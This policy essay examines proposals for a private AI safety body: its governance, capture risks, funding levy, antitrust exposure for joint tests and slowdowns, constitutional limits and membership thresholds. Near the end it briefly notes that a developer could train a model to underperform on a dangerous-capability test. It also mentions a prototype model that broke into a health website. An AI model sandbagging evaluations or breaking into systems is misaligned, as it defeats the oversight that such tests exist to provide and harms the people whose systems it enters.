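OpenAI wants to build federal oversight on CAISI, and Thomas agrees that CAISI has the core expertise. He would move its testing of new models and coordination between agencies into the new supervisor, and leave the rest in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards but does not regulate. Some members of the Standards Authority's working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the Authority to run additional tests,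 according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If CAISI does lack resources, the government could also solve the problem by giving it more money.

Thomas accepts that Congress could give an ordinary agency the advantages of his private body, such as high salaries, funding from the industry and faster rulemaking, but he argues that in practice it never does. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. His point about pay is fair, but he overstates how unusual the other features are. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay and sets its own pay scales.

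Thomas's better argument is that any federal AI regulator would follow the policy of the party in power, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore wants a private board whose members only the board itself could remove. This would protect its members more than it protected their rules. The supervisor would still have to approve each rule, and a president who disliked AI regulation could have the supervisor reject every one.

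### Competing private bodies

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license several private bodies, and each would certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the government withdrew a body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose this protection.

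California's Senate Bill 813 has a similar structure. As Thomas described it in April 2026, when the legislature was still considering it, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations". Participation would be voluntary, and AI companies that passed these organizations' checks would gain some protection from liability. The companies would have no direct role in writing the standards. Thomas considers this exclusion a mistake because the commission would lack the companies' knowledge, though people who worry mainly about capture should favor it.

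Several bodies could try different tests and learn which work best. A new developer that thought one body favoured its competitors could go to another. But developers might pick the most lenient body. Before 2008, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

Ball's threat to withdraw a body's licence is meant to prevent this. A careful developer should refuse to share a body with a careless one, because it could lose its protection through the other's mistake. Thomas objects that this pressure from other members disappears when a body has very few of them. A dozen developers divided equally among four bodies would leave three in each, and a developer alone in a body would face no such pressure. The scheme also depends on how much developers fear being sued, and they fear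 it less if a catastrophe would bankrupt them.

### How the largest developers could capture the body

An AI safety rule can exclude a competitor without costing much, although the usual worry is about rules that cost small firms more than large ones. For example, a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous sounds sensible, and a company that runs its models on its own servers can easily comply. For an open-weight developer, it would amount to a ban. The companies voting for the rule might sincerely want to prevent a disaster, but they would also be removing free alternatives to their products. Li Jia reports that some people in the industry already fear that the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers will have trouble taking part in writing its standards.

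Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in AI than among stockbrokers. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so a newcomer that can afford it can also afford compliance. This argument applies to fees and paperwork, but not to the open-weight example, where the problem is what the rule forbids. It also doesn't apply to a long testing period, during which an established company keeps selling its older models while a newcomer has nothing to sell.

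His July design removes open-weight models from the industry body's authority and has the supervisor write the rules for companies that deploy them. Those companies would not have to obey rules that their competitors wrote, but they would have no vote either.

Some developers also own shares in others. By 2025 Google and Amazon had each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft had in OpenAI. These five companies and Meta are the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum. If each had one seat, as Thomas suggested in April, Google, Amazon and Anthropic would hold half the industry votes. They wouldn't necessarily vote together, because a minority shareholder cannot dictate a company's position on safety and Google competes directly with Anthropic. But all three would lose money if a rule hurt Anthropic.

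### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. A board of 12, for example, could have seven independents and five industry governors. Seven votes are enough to pass a rule. If the five industry governors agree, they need only two independents to join them. The independents can pass a rule against the industry's wishes only if all seven agree.

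How the independent governors are chosen probably matters more than how many there are. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate needs a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, because he wants governors whom both sides respect. But three of the five industry governors could block anyone they expected to be troublesome. If they blocked every replacement as the independents' terms ran out, the industry would have a five-to-four majority after three departures. Thomas doesn't propose a rule for this case. Letting governors stay until a successor takes over would prevent that majority, but the industry could still screen out strict candidates.

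There is little evidence that an independent majority prevents capture. After the Nasdaq pricing scandal, FINRA's predecessor gave more seats to public governors, but it also spent more on enforcement and was under pressure from the SEC, so nobody can isolate the effect of the extra seats.

Thomas expects elections to stop any one firm from pushing through rules that suit only itself. Whether they would depends on the voting method, which he does not specify. If six developers filled three seats by a separate majority vote for each, four allied firms could take all three. If each firm instead cast a single vote and the top three candidates won, any two firms that agreed on a candidate would be sure of a seat. The second method would protect a minority much better, but it would not help an open-weight company that had no vote.

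The levy is meant to keep the body from depending on the firms it examines. Providers of computing power would pay a percentage of spending on computing and pass the cost on to their customers. If that spending came to $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million, enough to pay 200 engineers $1 million each. Congress would set a minimum rate so that the providers could not underfund the body, and a maximum rate to limit its growth.

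Much of the money would still come through companies that build frontier models or have large stakes in them, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest providers of computing power. Their legal duty to pay would protect the body. Some customers that train no frontier models, such as hospitals and universities, would share the cost. Resentment of such levies helped end the Dutch product boards.

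Some good evidence supports paying auditors independently of the firms they check. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the common fund may not explain most of the effect, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model. The result still counts against the White House accord, which has each company hire its own auditor.

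The last safeguard is a supervisor that can act alone. Thomas argues that without pressure, the industry's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The supervisor he proposes could require the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the body's response was inadequate. It could also punish a developer directly, or sanction the body for failing to enforce its rules.

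Other industries provide more evidence for this safeguard than for the other three. The SEC forced changes on the stockbrokers' association, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut Peach Bottom, and Australia's online safety regulator replaced two codes that it found too weak. These agencies were willing to use their powers, but a president who dismisses warnings about AI risk as hoaxes may appoint a supervisor who never uses them. The Standards Authority would start with no supervisor able to use such powers.

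### Who speaks for the public and for employees?

Thomas's independent governors would qualify by having no material business relationship with a developer, and would not directly represent the public. He wants people with political judgment and experience of confronting managers, much like activist investors. Civil society groups might help choose the first governors if Congress did not name them. The board would choose later governors, subject to a veto by the supervisor. The public could comment on proposed rules, but the details of tests for biological or cyber weapons would probably have to stay secret.

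A statute could reserve some seats for people chosen by a scientific academy or the state governments, and give the industry no power to block them. Thomas cites a finding that 80 per cent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, but this is little evidence of which kind of body they would trust.

The people under discussion for the Standards Authority are well known, but none is an obvious representative of the public. The Information's sources named Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, as possible chief executives. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and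 sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to Li Jia, nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. Christiano's knowledge of AI risk would make him a valuable adviser, but his board seat would be a conflict of interest if he had a vote.

Employees are often the first to notice that a test has gone badly or that managers have ignored a result. In the July design, each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across the industry and could take concerns straight to the board. A licence that officers could carry to another employer might make it easier for them to refuse to sign. Thomas also wanted strong protection for whistleblowers, but he gave employees no seats. In most of Germany's accident-insurance bodies, workers fill half the seats.

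Protection from dismissal may matter more than a licence. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that three OpenAI researchers said in October that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is the researchers' own account. A safety officer who feared the same treatment might sign, or the company might find another licensed officer who would. Requiring the body to hear from any officer who refused to sign or lost the job could reduce this risk.

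Giving employees seats on the board would protect the public less than it does in Germany, where the workers on the board represent the people who get hurt. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have worked for the developer, and employees who own shares in it may want a quick release as much as their managers do.

### Critics who want law and critics who want no body

David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work until he resigned, told the Los Angeles Times that letting the developers police themselves is "no substitute for hard law". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, similarly told a conference in Dublin that the industry must get over its "allergy" to regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*. Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient. The Australian government is acting on this view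 by planning a regulator that will oversee developers whether or not the industry has its own body.

These objections apply most strongly to the Standards Authority. They matter less to Thomas's plan, in which the rules would bind every developer by law, though a private board would still write the first draft. Australia's government can avoid relying on a private board, but it will have to hire people who understand the models, and the developers it wants to regulate are mostly abroad.

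Opponents of any new body include investors and company founders who met in San Francisco in October at an event organised by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Speakers there said that the government's hands-off policy would raise profits for companies selling AI for defence and security. That explains why they like the policy, but it is not evidence that the policy is safe. A better argument against a new body is that nobody yet knows which safety tests work, so if every developer has to use the same ones, they may all miss the same danger. This is a good reason to let companies add their own tests, but a weak one for opposing a common minimum or a common duty to report accidents.

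Li Jia reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a different doubt, which was that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's record gives some support to this view. The companies could address the doubt by stating in the new body's founding rules what happens to a member that fails a test.

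The accord President Trump signed makes each company responsible for its own technology and gives no company the right to inspect another. This is looser than the arrangement he described. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying of the signatories, "They're going to be policing each other". The accord's terms are close to what Jensen Huang argued for at Dumfries House, but his company and Meta also signed a text which allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

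## Would such a body be lawful?

A voluntary body and a compulsory one face different legal problems. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to, and the planned Standards Authority would have little protection from it without the government's backing. A statute could give a compulsory body that protection, but the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to private people.

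### Agreeing on a test and agreeing to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, so the firms get no chance to justify them.

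Suppose three developers agree to run the same 30-day test for dangerous biological knowledge, but each still decides what to build, how fast to work and when to start the test. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, because a common test can improve products and help customers understand what they are buying. An agreement that none of the three will release a new model before June looks much more like a limit on output, because customers would have to wait even for a model that had passed every test.

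Safety is not a general defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei's case for pacing AI is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument, since he too thinks that competition makes firms careless.

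David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers limited their options by asking for a slowdown. They could have stressed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a by-product. Better wording wouldn't make an agreement lawful if its real purpose was delay. But Lawrence's argument is much easier to make for a delay that lasts as long as a test takes than for one that lasts until a fixed date.

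### When rivals misuse a safety standard

Even a lawful standards body can be sued if its members use it against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers. In the 1970s McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted part of this code. He helped to draft a question to the society, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted an answer implying that a device made by a small rival, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing.

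An AI body could likewise have to pay for what an engineer on loan from a developer does in its name. Recruiting staff carefully won't remove this risk if members can still bring in enough people to swing a vote. In the early 1980s, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments turn into law. They signed up 230 people to attend one meeting and vote against plastic tubing, which lost by 394 to 390. One of the steel companies, Allied Tube, argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which the antitrust laws allow. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1988 because the voters were private people with a financial interest.

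Open-weight developers could bring a similar lawsuit over a rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models after release. The body would have a better defence if it had let them take part, given technical reasons in writing and considered less drastic rules.

### Agreements to be no safer than the law requires

Firms can also break competition law by agreeing not to outdo one another on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American car makers and their trade association of holding back pollution controls. It alleged that they had agreed to introduce new devices only at the same time, and had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. They fitted them a year earlier, after the state approved devices from outside suppliers. The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt. The consent decree banned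 them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents on these controls for free.

The EU's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of its founding treaty, which specifically covers agreements to limit "technical development". In July 2021 the European Commission used it to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had been developing systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car could go between AdBlue refills, which removed the incentive to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their separate agreement on a standard filler neck for the tank.

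AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing that 30 days of testing is enough. A safety body should therefore set minimums and state that any member may test for longer or publish more. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned that AI companies could also face charges if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

EU competition law allows some restrictive rules that serve the public interest. In the *Wouters* case of 2002, the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The ban restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect their clients' secrets. In a 2023 case about football's proposed Super League, the court made clear that this reasoning does not apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition.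 Such an agreement needs an exemption under Article 101(3). To qualify, the agreement must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave some competition in place.

### Incident reports

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk of the agreements that AI developers might make. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to sharing information about model weaknesses, malicious uses and defensive techniques, but warns that discussing release dates or training budgets is much riskier.

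A useful report on the prototype that broke into the Australian health website would explain how the model got in and what would have stopped it. Rivals don't need to know when OpenAI planned to release the model. The body's staff could remove such details before passing the report on, but sending data through a third party does not by itself make the exchange lawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared software, partly because the hotels had given the software company confidential data. Another appeals court had dismissed a similar case a year earlier, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

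Uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent even harmless cooperation. According to Just Security, fear of that law is why AI developers have not responded jointly to distillation campaigns, in which outsiders train their own models on the answers of a developer's model.

### A common test before release

A common test carries more legal risk, because failing it can keep a product off the market. In the United States, courts would normally apply the rule of reason if the test had a real technical purpose and each developer chose its own release date. The legal risk would be greater if the body let developers vote on whether a rival had passed.

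The European Commission's 2023 guidelines give more assurance that a standard is lawful if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. An AI body would struggle to meet the last condition, because a voluntary test does little to prevent free riding. A binding test could still be lawful in the EU, but the body's members would have to justify it on its merits.

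### A joint slowdown

A joint slowdown is the most legally risky of these agreements for the companies. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified, pause work on similar models, and resume once there are adequate safeguards.

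The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to pausing. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He also points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, are evidence of an agreement.

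On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (named in the suit as SpaceXAI). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs mainly rely on public responses to Amodei's essay made on the day he published it. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to "collective restraint".

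The subscribers must prove that there was an agreement to follow the essay, which is different from applauding it, and that they lost something. Both are hard to prove. A federal judge recently dismissed claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

The possible damages could still deter a company from joining a slowdown. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month for six months. The loss would be $120 million, which US law triples to $360 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

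### How a body could get protection

Congress could remove most of the problem by ordering developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, because, as Felstead notes, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Congress could also create a supervised body like FINRA. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim against the fixed commissions charged by members of the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions. A narrower statute could exempt specific kinds of cooperation. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and an article in Lawfare suggests using that law as a model for AI safety.

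An existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers a little protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and standards work under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual loss if the participants notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial. A standards organisation qualifies only if its process is open and balanced and includes a right of appeal. Even then, the statute protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

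A US state can also shield a private body from federal antitrust law, but only if state officials actively supervise it. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth and claimed immunity as a state agency. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2015 because nobody independent of the dental business had reviewed the orders. A supervisor must examine the substance of a decision and be able to reject or change it. If California wanted to shield an AI body, its officials would therefore have to review the body's decisions, not merely have the power to do so.

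Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security notes that these often take months. Neither stops customers or state attorneys general from suing. General guidelines would be quicker to use, but the agencies withdrew theirs on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to leave collaborations alone if the companies' combined market share is at most 20 per cent, or 25 per cent for research. That wouldn't help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose combined share is probably well above both limits.

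The last route is the Defense Production Act of 1950. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can develop a "voluntary agreement" with companies and chair their meetings. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used the Act this way in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Act could probably cover work on cyberattacks or biological weapons more easily than a general slowdown.

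Informal encouragement from the White House does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that only approval in the form Congress had set would have protected them. The president's signature on the White House accord may therefore not protect companies that write standards together under it.

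### What the authorities said in 2026

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He stressed that this was his personal opinion.

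OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. This seems to conflict with Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Most likely, the requests either concerned a joint slowdown, which carries much more legal risk than talks, or came from other companies.

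Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, also thought existing law was adequate. He promised to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under President Biden, agreed that genuine safety work needs no exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts asked about this in November rejected an exemption but wanted guidance.

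The European Commission issued guidance in the third quarter of 2026 on how dominant companies can break the law by excluding rivals. It could matter if one developer came to dominate the market, but it doesn't cover what a group of developers may agree.

Ferguson is right that the largest developers would gain from being allowed to coordinate behind new barriers to entry. But his objection is strongest against a broad exemption that leaves the companies in charge, and much weaker against a published letter approving one incident-reporting scheme that any developer may join. Developers should probably start by asking for such a letter, since even a refusal would show them where the legal limit is.

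### How much public power can a private body hold?

Competition law would matter less if Congress made a body's rules binding, but the courts would then ask whether a private group was exercising government power. When the Supreme Court struck down the 1933 industry codes in *Schechter Poultry*, it objected that Congress had given the president almost no guidance on which codes to approve. It added that Congress could not let trade associations make law.

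A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court rejected a statute that let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal, together with the representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Companies that disagreed had to obey their competitors, and no official could change the result. Congress then passed a law that let coal producers only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld it in 1940. A private body may therefore help to regulate an industry if a government agency has real control over that body.

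The Supreme Court applied this rule again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. US telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private non-profit estimates how much the fund needs. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission can revise the estimates and makes the final decision.

Estimating costs is easier to supervise than punishing people, and the lower courts disagree about bodies that do both. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules on racetrack safety and the drugging of horses. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found it unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not overrule its policy choices. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules. The Fifth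 Circuit then upheld the authority's rulemaking but not its enforcement, because the authority could still investigate and punish people on its own.

After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider their decisions on the authority. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld it again in December 2025, while the Fifth Circuit again struck down its enforcement powers on 11 June 2026. The Eighth Circuit had yet to rule. This split makes another Supreme Court case likely.

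In 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine sued in response, arguing that FINRA's whole structure was unlawful. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but did not decide whether the rest of the structure was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

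In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of Alpine's remaining claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The judge said the firm would have to take its demand for a jury trial directly to an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned to appeal.

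| Arrangement | Private power | Government control | Position in the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes, 1933 | Trade associations wrote binding rules | President approved them, with little guidance from Congress | Unconstitutional |
| Coal hours, 1935 | Large producers and miners' representatives set hours for all | None | Unconstitutional |
| Coal prices, 1937 | Producers proposed prices | A commission could change or reject them | Constitutional |
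| Telephone fund | A non-profit estimates costs | A commission can revise the estimates | Constitutional |
| Horse-racing authority | Writes and enforces safety rules | The FTC can change rules and review penalties | Appeals courts disagree |
| FINRA | Writes and enforces rules for brokers | The SEC can change rules and review penalties | Still operating; expulsion must probably wait for SEC review |

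### The constitutional objection to a FINRA for AI

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that better supervision would not be enough to make such a regulator constitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal power must take office in one of a few ways, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's governors did not take office in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that FINRA is therefore unconstitutional and that a similar body for AI would be too. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

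FINRA answers in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) that it is a private corporation continuing a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation in the securities business. *Between Contract and Command* argues that critics treat such bodies like public agencies and ignore the contracts behind them. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar reply from the horse-racing authority, holding that the authority's directors need no federal appointment because it is private.

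The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that the government could then avoid any constitutional limit by setting up a corporation. This is a serious objection to a compulsory body, since brokers have to join FINRA and their contracts with it are therefore weak evidence of consent. An AI body would have even less tradition to rely on than FINRA does. But FINRA and its predecessor have operated since 1939, and no court has shut them down for this reason, so Morgan is describing what he thinks the law should be more than what courts have decided.

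Congress could avoid the argument by having a government official appoint the board, as the SEC does for the body that inspects American auditors. The Supreme Court approved those appointments in 2010 but struck down the rule that made the members very hard to dismiss. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it also ruled against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Thomas's proposal that only an AI body's own board could remove its members would be at risk of being struck down if a court decided that they were federal officers. Letting the supervisor remove them would be legally safer, but would give the president much of the influence that Thomas wants to prevent.

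*Slaughter* may also affect the choice of supervisor. In *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, Somin (2026) asks whether agencies that Congress meant to be independent can lawfully continue to exist without that independence. A supervisor inside an ordinary department, such as the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI, would avoid this question.

A cautious design would let the private body draft rules, run tests and recommend penalties, but no rule or serious penalty would take legal effect until the supervisor approved it. Thomas's July version partly follows this design. If a dangerous model had to come off the market at once, the supervisor could order the removal itself and hear the developer's objections within days.

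Without such safeguards, a developer might escape the body's penalties by suing in a favourable court. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has its headquarters in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's ruling applies. An injunction already stops the horse-racing authority from enforcing its rules in Louisiana, though it still enforces them in other states.

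## Can a body keep up with a small industry that changes within months?

A safety body that survives legal challenges still has to work in an industry of perhaps a dozen firms that replace their best models every few months. With so few firms, it would be hard to find inspectors who were not rivals even if models changed slowly. The speed of change is a separate problem because it makes tests out of date, and it would do so even in an industry with thousands of firms and plenty of inspectors.

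### A dozen firms or fewer

With only six firms, each chief executive can know all the others and follow what their firms release. Six firms form 15 pairs, compared with more than five million among FINRA's 3,200 or so members. Small groups also reach unanimity more easily. If each firm independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a rule, six firms will all accept it 53 per cent of the time, and 12 firms only 28 per cent.

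A refusal does more damage in a small group, though. If one stockbroker in 3,200 ignored a rule, the rule would still protect nearly all customers, but a single AI developer may serve hundreds of millions of people. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can go ahead without Meta, but their body will cover less of the danger as Meta's models become more capable.

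A small membership also makes it hard to protect secrets. Even if the body removes a company's name from an incident report, the other five members can probably still guess it. With only a few disputes a year, the body would also be slow to build the precedents that firms need to work out how a vague rule applies.

INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities because those utilities rarely competed. For AI developers, which do compete, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest a different arrangement in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would lend engineers to build shared testing tools, but outside institutions such as the research organisation RAND would test the models, and money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety specifications. A borrowed engineer could then improve the tools without seeing a rival's unreleased model. Testers would be hard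 to find, however. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy concede that nobody has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, and that the people with the skills increasingly work for the developers. They propose scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, but it would take years to produce many evaluators this way.

Experts are also expensive. Thomas estimates that a good engineer costs $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost each of 12 members about $8 million, or each of three members about $33 million. FINRA's planned expenses for 2026 average less than $400,000 per member firm. Frontier developers can easily afford the larger sums, but a member that pays a third of the budget can threaten to leave and withdraw its funding. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies sign multiyear agreements that tie funding to model access, so that none could quietly withdraw funding or access. Thomas's proposed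 compulsory levy on computing power would secure funding but not model access.

### Who has to belong?

Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. He says only a handful of models crossed that threshold in July 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts the same figure as a placeholder, but warns that counting operations covers some models that pose little risk and misses others that pose more. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, show how misleading the count can be.

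| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No |

The three scores are too close to rank with confidence, yet xAI apparently used about 86 times as much computation as Moonshot. Even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would not cover Kimi K2.5. Epoch calls its training figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and gives none for later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A body that used this threshold would therefore have to make developers disclose how much computation they used for training.

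A developer could stay below the threshold by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 operations, dividing the work between affiliated companies, or training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Thomas would let the supervisor designate a company individually if it had clearly arranged its affairs to avoid the rules. That would close the loophole, but an efficient newcomer could no longer be sure that staying below the published threshold would exempt it from the rules.

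Revenue is easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares companies too small to afford compliance. On its own, it would cover a large software company that trains no frontier models and miss a laboratory funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year or so without selling a product. A developer that gives its model away could also stay below the threshold indefinitely. California's 2025 law uses both measures. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, counting their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Requiring both reduces the number of developers covered but still misses efficient models and well-funded laboratories without sales. Thomas would include start-ups that develop new models, partly so that they get a say.

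Google wants to replace the placeholder with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This would measure the danger directly, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether its developer belongs, so the body would need power over companies that are not yet members. The test could bring in a small security firm whose only product is a tool for finding software flaws. It could also miss a developer that trained its model to do badly on the test, or tested it without the extra software that customers would later attach.

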